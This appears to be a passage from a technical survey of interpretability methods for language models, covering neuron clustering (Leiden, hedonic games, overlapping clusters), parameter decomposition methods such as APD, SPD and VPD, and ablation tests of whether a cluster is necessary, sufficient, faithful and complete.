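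Simply dropping the rule of one cluster per neuron does not work either. If neuron 3 counted fully in both triangles, the score would be $6 - 6\gamma$, higher than that of any partition when $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. But listing the same triangle again would add $3 - 3\gamma$ each time, so a score that allows overlap would need some penalty for counting a pair twice.

Shilov and colleagues applied this model to the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, using co-attribution z-scores as edge weights and six values of the threshold $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024. Each neuron is either important or not on a given prompt, and the z-score of two neurons equals the correlation between these yes-or-no values times $\sqrt{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of prompts. With ten million prompts, a $\gamma$ of 32 therefore requires an average correlation of at least 0.01 over the pairs in a cluster, and a $\gamma$ of 1,024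 requires about 0.32. With one million prompts, the same correlations would correspond to values of $\gamma$ about a third as large, so the thresholds do not carry over to other amounts of data.

### How the Leiden algorithm searches

Even a small graph has far too many partitions to try them all. The Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, introduced, starts with every neuron in a cluster of its own and repeats three steps:

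1. It takes the neurons one at a time and moves each to the cluster where it raises the score most. After each move, it checks that neuron's neighbours again.
2. Within each resulting cluster, it starts over from single neurons and merges them only where a merger raises the score. It picks among such mergers at random, with larger gains more likely. Some clusters come out of this step in several pieces.
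3. It turns each piece into a single node of a smaller graph and returns to the first step. Pieces of one cluster start out together, but each can now move as a whole.

The older Louvain algorithm has no second step, and moving a shared neuron can disconnect the cluster it leaves. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2, the five neurons of the two triangles are in one cluster, and neuron 3 also has edges of weight 1 to all ten members of another cluster. Moving neuron 3 to that cluster raises its contribution to the score from 3.2 to 8, so the algorithm moves it. Neurons 1, 2, 4 and 5 stay in one cluster, although no edge now joins neurons 1 and 2 to neurons 4 and 5.

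Splitting that cluster would raise its score from 0.8 to 1.6, but no single move produces the split. Neuron 1 contributes 0.4 where it is, 0 on its own and −1.2 if it follows neuron 3. Louvain therefore leaves the cluster intact, while Leiden's second step finds the two pairs and allows them to separate. In experiments by Traag and colleagues, up to 25% of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

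Leiden guarantees connected clusters. If it runs until the partition stops changing, it also guarantees that moving a subset of a cluster elsewhere would never raise the score. It does not guarantee the best partition overall, and it still assigns neuron 3 to only one cluster.

### Neurons as players in a game

Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the global score with a condition on the members of each group. In their hedonic game, each neuron is a player whose utility depends only on which other neurons are in its group. Its utility is the average value of its pairings with its three best partners in the group. The value of a pair is either the correlation-based score or the pairwise ablation score, both described above.

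A group of neurons blocks a partition if every member would have a strictly higher utility in that group than in its present cluster. A partition is stable if no group blocks it. Stability does little to determine where a shared neuron belongs. In the two triangles, suppose an edge is worth 1 and a missing edge 0, and each neuron's utility is half the total value of its two best partners in its cluster. If the clusters are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, the first three neurons have utility 1 and the last two have ½. The group {3, 4, 5} would raise neurons 4 and 5 to 1, but it does not block the partition because neuron 3 already has 1. The partition into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} is stable for the same reason.

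A layer has too many possible groups to check each one, so the method uses a sample to get a weaker guarantee. A partition is $\varepsilon$-stable if a group drawn at random from some chosen distribution blocks it with probability at most $\varepsilon$. To look for such a partition, the Top-Cover algorithm samples many groups of two to ten neurons, favouring those with high utilities. For each neuron, it finds the sampled group in which that neuron's utility is highest and draws arrows from the neuron to its best partners in that group. It then looks for a set of neurons that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrows leading out of the set. It makes this set a cluster, removes it from the pool, and repeats the process with the remaining neurons.

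Chowdhury and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and aimed for 90% confidence. With these values, their formula requires about 24 billion samples per round for a layer of 14,336 neurons, up to a constant factor. They drew 800,000 candidate groups and kept the best 80,000, so the guarantee probably does not cover the clusters they report, and support for those clusters has to come from the experimental results.

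The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. They applied the corrections only to the MLPs of layers 7 to 14. Given a search query and a passage, a model learned to output one number. Depending on the task, this was the share of the query's terms that occur in the passage, the average frequency of those terms relative to the passage's length, or the passage's relevance. The baselines were random groups of the same sizes, k-means clusters of neurons with similar activations, and hierarchical clusters.

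In the table, the two synergy columns give averages over the nine combinations of model and task. "Pairwise" is the average interaction between two neurons in a cluster, and "ratio" is the sum of these interactions divided by the sum of the single-neuron effects. The second-to-last column gives ranges over models and tasks, and the last column gives ranges over tasks alone.

| Clusters | Pairwise synergy | Ratio | Loss of performance after ablation | Share of target's variance predicted |
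|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.12 |
| K-means | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Hierarchical | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Hedonic, correlation | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Hedonic, ablation | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.42–0.47 |

Chowdhury and colleagues report that their ablation-based clusters had average synergy gains of 0.29 pairwise and 0.49 in the ratio. In their conclusion they describe these as gains over the strongest baseline, but in their appendix the comparison is with k-means, which had the lowest synergy. The gains over random groups were about 0.13 pairwise and just under 0.4 in the ratio. Some gain is expected because the ablation-based method selects pairs that score high on much the same quantity. The doubts about how they measured that quantity apply here too.

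The ablation results are better evidence. Removing a hedonic cluster lowered performance on new data three to five times as much as removing a k-means or hierarchical cluster. Removing random groups of the same sizes as the hedonic clusters barely lowered it, so cluster size does not explain the difference.

The drops are surprisingly large, though. Fine-tuning raised Llama's ranking score from 0.18 to 0.75 on one of the two test sets, and removing one cluster lowered it by 0.14, about a quarter of that gain. Each of the eight layers has about 500 clusters with more than one neuron, or roughly 4,000 in total. Either their effects overlap heavily, or the averages cover only a selection of important clusters.

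To ablate a cluster, the researchers reset its neurons' weights to their values from before fine-tuning, rather than setting the neurons' activations to zero. The test therefore measures what LoRA added to those neurons, and it might miss a cluster that the original model already used for the task. It is an open question whether the method would find useful clusters in an ordinary language model that hasn't been fine-tuned to produce a single number.

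They also tried to follow clusters through the network and classed most of them, typically 60–75%, as vanishing from one layer to the next. This is weak evidence that the computation stops there, because the residual stream carries a cluster's output to every later layer and they checked only the next one. The formula for matching clusters also cannot be right as printed. It uses the index of each source neuron to pick a column of a weight matrix, but Llama has 14,336 source neurons and the matrix has only 4,096 columns, one for each dimension of the residual stream.

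### Letting a neuron belong to several clusters

Leiden and Top-Cover both assign each neuron to exactly one cluster. Four methods considered here could let a neuron belong to more than one. Researchers have tried two of them, pooling several partitions and factorising activations, on the neurons of language models. Edge clustering was developed for other kinds of network, and fractional hedonic games are only a suggestion for future work.

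Pooling the clusters found at several resolutions, as Shilov and colleagues did, can recover real overlap when a neuron's two clusters differ in size or density. Suppose a neuron forms a triangle with two others, connected by edges of weight 3, and also belongs to a group of five whose members are all connected by edges of weight 2. At resolution $\gamma$, the neuron contributes $6 - 2\gamma$ to the score if it is placed in the triangle and $8 - 4\gamma$ if it is placed in the group of five. The best partition keeps the group of five whole when $\gamma$ is between 0.6 and 1, and the triangle whole when $\gamma$ is between 1 and 2. Pooling the clusters from both ranges therefore recovers both.

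When the two triangles are equal, changing $\gamma$ does not help. A pooled list will contain a cluster of all five neurons, one of the triangles, and a leftover pair. It will contain the second triangle only if another run breaks the tie the other way.

Wide variation in cluster size is another reason to use several resolutions. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2008), in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, concluded that no single global criterion seems able to detect all clusters when their sizes vary this much. In Llama, pooling clusters from several resolutions raised the share of prompts with a working cluster from 5.7% at the best single resolution to 10.3%. But a neuron that appears in two pooled clusters does not necessarily have two functions, since the clusters may be a coarse and a fine version of the same one.

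**Clustering edges.** A person may belong to a family and a workplace, but most of their relationships belong to one or the other. *Link communities reveal multi-scale complexity in networks* (Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann, 2009) therefore partitions the edges of a graph and assigns each node to every cluster that contains one of its edges. The method compares only edges that share a node. Two edges that connect nodes $i$ and $j$ to a common node are similar if $i$ and $j$ have similar neighbourhoods, where a node's neighbourhood is the node itself and every node it has an edge to. The similarity is the number of nodes in both neighbourhoods divided by the number in at least one.

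In the two triangles, the edges from neuron 3 to neurons 1 and 2 have similarity 1, because neurons 1 and 2 have the same neighbourhood. Other pairs of edges within a triangle have similarity 0.6 or 1. The edges from neuron 3 to neurons 1 and 4 have similarity 0.2, because the neighbourhoods of neurons 1 and 4 contain five neurons in total and share only neuron 3. The algorithm merges the most similar edges first, so stopping at any similarity between 0.6 and 0.2 makes each triangle a cluster, with neuron 3 in both.

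Ahn and colleagues stop merging clusters of edges where the partition density is highest. For each cluster, they count the edges beyond the minimum needed to keep its nodes connected and divide by the largest possible excess. The partition density is the average of these values, weighted by the number of edges in each cluster. It is 1 for the two triangles, 1/3 if all six edges are in one cluster, and 0 if merging stops before either triangle is complete. The method therefore finds the two triangles without anyone choosing a threshold.

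Ahn and colleagues tested the method on eleven social, biological and other networks, including one of word associations, where its clusters fitted what was known about the nodes better than those of three established methods. Neurons may be harder to cluster this way because a co-attribution edge adds up co-occurrences over all prompts, so if two neurons work together in two different computations, their single edge mixes both. The number of comparisons is another obstacle, since a neuron with 10,000 edges gives about 50 million pairs of edges to compare.

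**Soft membership.** A neuron can also belong to several clusters to different degrees. The definition of modularity that Lange and colleagues use allows this, provided that the neuron's shares add up to 1. In the Constant Potts Model, sharing a neuron does not improve the best possible score. For example, giving neuron 3 a half share in each triangle scores $4 - 4\gamma$, the same as putting it wholly in one. The score changes in proportion to each share, so moving a neuron entirely into its best cluster never lowers the score.

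Non-negative factorisation has no such limit on the total. It looks for a table $H$ of memberships, none of them negative, such that the score of each pair is approximately

$$S_{ij} \approx \sum_c H_{ic} H_{jc} .$$

For the two triangles, the overlapping membership matrix from the first section is a perfect solution. For example, neurons 1 and 2 share a cluster and have an edge of weight 1, while neurons 1 and 4 share no cluster and have no edge. If we ignore each neuron's score with itself, this matrix is the only perfect solution with two clusters, apart from reordering its columns.

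The version tried on language models factorises activations rather than interactions. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) start with a matrix $A$ that has a row for each neuron in a layer and a column for each token of a text, and approximate it as $A \approx ZY$. Each column of $Z$ is a combination of neurons, and $Y$ gives the strength of each combination at each token. $Y$ must be non-negative, but $Z$ can have negative entries because neurons in a gated MLP can have negative activations. The method keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$, a fixed percentage of the layer. A neuron can therefore be in any number of columns, but every column has the same number of neurons, however many its computation uses.

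In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, more than 75% of the combinations responded more strongly to sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones. Strengthening a combination while the model wrote text also pushed the text towards the concept more effectively than features from sparse autoencoders did. The language model GPT-4o-mini described the concepts and scored the results. Combinations for related concepts overlapped in an interpretable way. For example, those for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons and differed in a few specific to each day.

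This is the most direct evidence so far from a clustering method that allows overlap, but it concerns neurons that are active together. Strengthening a combination shows that it can influence the output, but doesn't establish that the model relies on it. In Shilov and colleagues' comparison, clusters built from activation scores alone passed the tests no more often than shuffled ones. Their search differed from factorisation in many ways, but the result is a reason to try factorising a table of effects on the output as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, considers the factorisation method competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations and notes that systematic large comparisons remain limited.

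**Fractional hedonic games.** Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that disjoint clusters fit poorly with neurons that serve several purposes. They suggest fractional hedonic games as a way to allow overlap, but give no construction. The name is misleading, because in the standard definition "fractional" means that a player's utility is the total value of its partners divided by the size of the group, and each player still belongs to only one group. Overlap would require a different kind of game, with a rule for how much of a neuron's activity counts towards each of its groups.

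## Dividing a shared neuron between its computations

If two clusters share a whole neuron, removing one cluster also removes that neuron from the other. An alternative is to divide what the neuron does among its computations. Researchers have tried this by sorting the inputs that excite a neuron and by splitting its incoming and outgoing weights.

### Sorting a neuron's inputs by what caused the response

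In *PURE*, a study of image-recognition models, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) assumed that when a neuron responds to both dogs and mazes, different lower-layer neurons drive it in each case. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most. On each image, they scored the contribution of every neuron in the layer below by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the upper neuron's activation with respect to it.

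Suppose a ReLU neuron has no bias and a weight of 1 from each of four lower neurons. An image of a dog activates the first two, and an image of a maze activates the last two. The neuron's activation is 2 for both images, but the contributions are (1, 1, 0, 0) for the dog and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the maze. K-means clustering sorts the 100 lists of contributions into a chosen number of groups, usually two, and each group becomes a "virtual neuron". A new image is assigned to the virtual neuron whose average list is closest to its own.

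To measure purity, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and passed the crops through CLIP, a model that places similar images close together. Crops from the same virtual neuron should be closer together than crops from different ones. By this measure, sorting by contributions worked better than sorting by the layer's activations in three ResNet models, and almost as well as sorting the crops directly with another image model, DINOv2. Activations reflect everything in the picture, so a neuron for vegetation on the horizon seemed to have varied inputs only because some pictures also contained boats or aeroplanes.

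However, k-means returns two groups even when a neuron has only one meaning. It split one neuron's images into lipstick and boars, which look unrelated, but another's into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. As with NeuronScope's groups, well-separated inputs don't establish whether the neuron has two meanings. Dreyer and colleagues suggest human judgements and controlled tests as further checks. The method also assigns each image to a single virtual neuron, even if the image shows two concepts, such as a dog in a maze. Both virtual neurons keep the original output weights, so the method separates the causes of a neuron's activation but not its effects.

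### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. It writes them as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. For example, suppose two features, A and B, feed two neurons through the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{P_A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{P_B},$$

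with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Both components pass through neuron 1. If only A is present, with value 1, the neurons receive 2 and 1. $P_A$ alone delivers the same, and $P_B$ adds nothing. Removing neuron 1 would damage the processing of both features, but removing $P_B$ leaves A's part of the neuron intact.

Each component here has rank one, which means that it is a column of numbers times a row of numbers:

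$$P_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row is the direction that the component reads from its input, and the column is the direction that it writes to its output.

Many other pairs of matrices add up to $W$. Splitting $W$ by neuron would put the top row in one component and the bottom row in the other, so feature A would need both. If A and B always occur alone and equally often, an input needs 1.5 components on average when the split is by neuron and 1 when it is by feature. The standard singular value decomposition is worse than either, because both of its components read mixtures of A and B, so every input needs both. Singular value decomposition also cannot produce more components than the rank of the matrix. Parameter decomposition can, so it can give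 three features that share two neurons one component each.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The method that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, attribution-based parameter decomposition or APD, finds the components by training them on three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} = \text{MSE}\Big(\theta, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimal}} = D\Big(f(x\,|\,\theta),\; f\big(x\,\big|\,\textstyle\sum_{c \in \text{top-}k} P_c\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}} = \sum_{c \in \text{top-}k}\,\sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p .$$

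The first loss makes the components add up to the network's weights, $\theta$. For the second, APD uses a gradient to score every component on each input, runs the network with only the top-scoring components (an average of $k$ per input), and measures how much the output changes, using $D$. The third raises the singular values $\lambda$ of each active component's matrices to a power $p$ below 1 and adds them up. Minimizing this sum pushes the components towards low rank.

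In a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, each column of the weight matrix belongs to one feature, so the correct decomposition is known. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as these columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% shorter.

A harder test used the network with 50 neurons and 100 ReLU functions described earlier, which spreads each function over several neurons. APD found a component for each function that used mostly the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues removed random halves of the components. The error rose only slightly when they kept the components for the active inputs, but a great deal otherwise. Some components also carried out part of a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

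APD does not scale because every component is as large as the whole network. A hundred components take a hundred times the memory. APD is also very sensitive to $k$, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. When $k$ is too high, one function spreads over several components.

### What random masking tests

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with the memory problem by using rank-one components that each belong to a single matrix. A component of a 3,072 × 768 matrix then takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Their method, SPD, also drops $k$. A small neural network predicts each component's causal importance $g_c(x)$, which is 1 if the component must stay on input $x$ and 0 if it can go. During training, SPD multiplies each component by a random mask,

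$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1},$$

and penalises any change in the output. An essential component always keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one gets any strength from 0 to 1.

Simply removing all the unneeded components at once would be a much weaker test. In the example above, an input with both A and B gives the neurons 5 and 1, and needs both $P_A$ and $P_B$. A decomposition could cheat by adding a special component for this input, along with its negative so that the total is still $W$:

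$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = P_A + P_B + Q + (-Q).$$

$Q$ alone delivers 5 and 1, so one component seems to be enough. Removing the other three together does not reveal the problem, but applying random masks does. With $Q$ kept, the neurons receive 10 and 2 if only $-Q$ is removed, and nothing if $P_A$ and $P_B$ are removed but $-Q$ stays. Without this test, a decomposition could have one component for every training input and reproduce every output without showing how the network works.

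The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ is the change in output when every matrix is masked at once. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}$ is the change when one matrix is masked at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. The last term keeps the importances low, since otherwise SPD could keep the other terms low by treating every component as essential.

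SPD recovered the columns of the toy superposition models almost perfectly, with lengths within about 3%. It also passed a test that APD failed, in which the researchers inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix into the network with five features. The network uses this matrix on every input, and a method prone to splitting could keep dividing it into narrower pieces. SPD found two components for the matrix and five for the features. SPD also handled 102 functions spread over three layers, where APD had struggled.

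The ground truth is not clearly established in some of these tests. In the network with 100 functions, APD divided the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function, while SPD found a single block of 50 components that are always needed together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had not been sure which result to expect. They think APD split the matrix incorrectly because of a poor choice of $k$. This is plausible, but their evidence is mainly that SPD's version reconstructs the network more cleanly.

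SPD still depends on its settings, though less than APD does. When $\beta_3$ is too low, a single feature uses many components. When it is too high, the block of 50 splits into roughly one piece per function, the importances fall below 1, and the output errors grow. The two- and three-layer results also varied with the random starting weights.

### A small language model

In a language model, an importance predictor that looks at one token at a time has to give a component the same importance at two occurrences of a word such as "bank", even if only the later one matters for the output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) therefore added attention to the predictor.

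In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to decompose a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one components, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these components at each position in a text.

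VPD has five loss terms. It keeps the random masks and the penalty on importance. A third term keeps small whatever part of the original weights the components leave out. The fourth uses masks chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible, because random masks rarely include the worst combination.

The fifth term discourages merged components. Rank one doesn't guarantee that a component does only one thing, since two components that write the same direction add up to another rank-one matrix:

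$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the two inputs never occur together, only one component is needed at a time whether or not the components are merged, so the importance penalty does not favor separating them. The extra term does favor separation. It adds about $n_c \log_2(1+n_c)$ for each component, where $n_c$ is the number of positions in a batch that need it. A merged component needed at 200 positions adds 1,530, while two separate ones needed at 100 each add 1,332 in total. Even so, some VPD runs showed signs of merging. A component would serve one computation when its input was strongly positive along the direction it reads, and an unrelated one when the input was strongly negative.

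Splitting seems to be less of a problem. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, and by a somewhat stricter count, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time. By contrast, transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP with many sparse units, used nearly all the units they had.

The components reproduce the model's predictions only roughly. The last column of the table shows what share of its total training compute the original model had used when it predicted text as well as the components do.

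| Components kept | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The model does much worse under masks chosen to damage it. After 20 steps of searching for the worst mask, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded components strongly affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up harmless noise from many inactive circuits until it changes the output. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

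The explanation depends heavily on how strict the masking is. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. When all unneeded components were simply removed, 14 components were enough to predict the bracket, but this small set failed completely under adversarial masks. A set that withstood these masks had 158 components.

### Larger models

The LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced VPD, called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A commenter on the post expected the method to work in principle but was unsure whether it could yet separate two circuits that are both often active.

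A later comparison in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) was less encouraging. It tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. A language model was given four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, where guessing gives 0.20. Cao and colleagues trained these versions of VPD themselves, so its developers might have got better results. However, the scores on the two larger models stayed near chance even when Cao and colleagues tried more favourable settings.

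Their own method, ASPD, scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It ties each component to one feature in a sparse description of the residual stream and switches the component on only when that feature is active. Its main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASPD}} = \|Wx - \hat y\|^2 + \lambda\,\|R - \hat R\|^2,$$

averaged over the text. $\hat y$ is the summed output of the active components, and $\hat R$ is the reconstruction of the residual stream $R$ from the active features. The components learn from the output of their own matrix, so the training signal does not have to travel back through the rest of the model.

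Cao and colleagues left two things out of ASPD, the requirement that the components add up to the weights and the masking tests, because these had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Without them, nothing in the loss rules out a component like $Q$. The odd-one-out test would not catch it either, since a component made for a narrow set of inputs could look coherent. An editing test does support ASPD. Removing its components from the Qwen matrix changed the intended features, relative to all others, 6.7 times as much as removing random components did, while the figure for VPD was 0.9.

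GPT-2 small is the largest model that any of these methods has decomposed throughout. Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 of its weight matrices, but they decomposed only one matrix in Qwen-3-8B.

### Compared with clusters of whole neurons

Splitting the weights means that a shared neuron doesn't have to be assigned to one cluster, and it makes finer edits possible. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that a single VPD component writes, and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, but their edit needed no training. Components can also describe attention, which clusters of MLP neurons leave out. Most of the query and key components that the researchers examined spanned several attention heads.

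However, dividing a neuron's weights does not always divide its computation. If neuron 1 in the example has a bias of −4 and a ReLU, its activation is 0 when only A or only B is present and 1 when both are, so it computes A AND B. $P_A$ supplies one input and $P_B$ the other, but neither contains the AND, which requires applying the ReLU to their sum. In the pairwise-AND construction of Hänni and colleagues, splitting the input weights would probably give one component for each feature and none for the ANDs. A cluster of whole neurons includes the nonlinearity, so it can represent the AND directly. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on how their components interact inside neurons.

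Components also depend on a second round of training, with its own settings and a learned estimate of which components are needed, so they can differ between researchers studying the same model, while its neurons do not. Like neurons, components still have to be grouped, because a rank-one component covers only one matrix and a computation usually runs through several. VPD's clustering step groups components that are needed at the same position in the text, so it can miss a computation in which one component acts on an earlier word and another on a later one.

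## Testing a cluster against the full network

A proposed cluster is a hypothesis, whether it consists of whole neurons or pieces of weight matrices. Researchers test it by removing either the cluster or the rest of the network and comparing the output with that of the intact network. Depending on the details of the test, a real cluster can fail or an incomplete one can pass.

### Necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity

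Shilov and colleagues use three tests. Each takes a prompt, a cluster $C$ and a set $S$ of layers in which the cluster has neurons, and compares the intact model's next-token distribution, $p$, with the distribution after an ablation:

$$\text{necessity} = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{-C}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{C|S}), \qquad \text{layer necessity} = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{-S}) .$$

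Setting the cluster's neurons in those layers to zero gives $p_{-C}$. Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero instead gives $p_{C|S}$, and setting both groups to zero gives $p_{-S}$. The sufficiency and layer-necessity ablations leave unchanged a few "always-on" neurons, which are important on a large share of all prompts. A cluster passes if necessity and layer necessity are large and sufficiency is small.

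The layer necessity test makes the sufficiency result meaningful. If the MLP neurons in $S$ contribute nothing to a prediction, removing them all changes nothing, and any cluster will seem sufficient. The necessity test rules out most such cases, but not all. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the network outside $S$ gives the correct one a lead of 6 logits. The cluster adds 8 to that lead, and the other neurons in $S$ subtract 8.

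| MLP neurons kept in $S$ | Lead | Probability of correct token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 0.998 | 0 |
| All except the cluster | −2 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| Only the cluster | 14 | 1.000 | 0.02 |
| None | 6 | 0.998 | 0 |

The cluster scores well on necessity (2.1) and sufficiency (0.02), but deleting every MLP neuron in $S$ would not change the prediction. The cluster cancels the effect of the other neurons, so these layers make no net contribution to the prediction for the cluster to explain.

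For the six-neuron "an" cluster described earlier, the median was 3.15 for layer necessity and 0.053 for sufficiency. The six neurons, together with the always-on ones, therefore restore nearly everything lost by emptying the MLPs of those layers. Oddly, removing only the six did more damage (4.99) than emptying the layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons promote different words, and the six normally outweigh them.

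Passing these tests is still a limited result, because attention and the MLPs of the other 26 layers remain intact and Shilov and colleagues intervene only at the last position of the prompt. They also try every consecutive run in the cluster's list of layers as $S$, so a cluster that spans ten layers has 55 chances to pass on each prompt. This is a good reason to compare the results with those of shuffled clusters, as they did.

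### Faithfulness and completeness

A different pair of scores measures one chosen behaviour instead of the whole distribution. Let $m$ be a number such as the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Arora and colleagues define

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\bar C)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]},$$

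where $M$ is the full model, $C$ keeps only the cluster, $\bar C$ keeps everything except the cluster, and $\varnothing$ keeps none of the candidate neurons. A perfect cluster has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so, confusingly, lower completeness is better.

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the model with everything ablated scores 0.5. With only the cluster kept, the score is 3.8, and with only the cluster removed, it is 0.7. Then

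$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{3.8-0.5}{4.0-0.5} = 0.94, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{0.7-0.5}{4.0-0.5} = 0.06 .$$

These averages can hide large errors on individual prompts. The cluster could average 3.8 by scoring 6.8 on one prompt and 0.8 on another, even if the full model scores 4.0 on both. KL divergence would detect this because it is never negative, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. It would also detect a cluster that preserves the difference between "is" and "are" but makes some unrelated word more likely than either.

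Wang and colleagues, who introduced completeness in a 2023 study of GPT-2 small, defined it more strictly. They required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any combination of the circuit's components was removed from both. A circuit of ten neurons has 1,023 such combinations, and for larger circuits researchers can test only a sample. Removing the whole circuit once is a practical substitute.

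### When necessity and sufficiency disagree

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a small circuit to show how the two scores can differ. The circuit's output is the AND of neurons 1 and 2 plus the OR of neurons 3 and 4. The output is 2 when all four neurons are active and 0 when all four are ablated.

| Candidate cluster | Output if kept alone | Output if removed | Faithfulness | Completeness |
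|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Either neuron of the OR pair (3 and 4) is sufficient for the OR, but neither is necessary. Each neuron of the AND pair (1 and 2) is necessary for the AND but not sufficient. The smallest faithful cluster will therefore leave out neuron 3 or 4, while the smallest complete cluster will leave out neuron 1 or 2.

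The direction of the experiment also affects which neurons it finds. Most searches start with a normal run and damage one component at a time. This reveals both members of an AND pair, where both neurons are needed, but can miss one or both members of an OR pair, where either is enough. Starting with a damaged run and restoring components reveals both members of an OR pair but can miss those of an AND pair, because restoring one alone does nothing. Chen and colleagues combine the two searches, treating a connection as part of an AND if only the damaging search finds it, part of an OR if only the restoring search does, and additive if both do. In the language models they studied, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, while ANDs joined different functions that were all needed. The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict; otherwise, additive connections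 end up in the wrong category.

A backup can also lie outside the candidate cluster. In language models, later components often compensate for the loss of an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads. They compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the part of the logit that the head's own output supplies:

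$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

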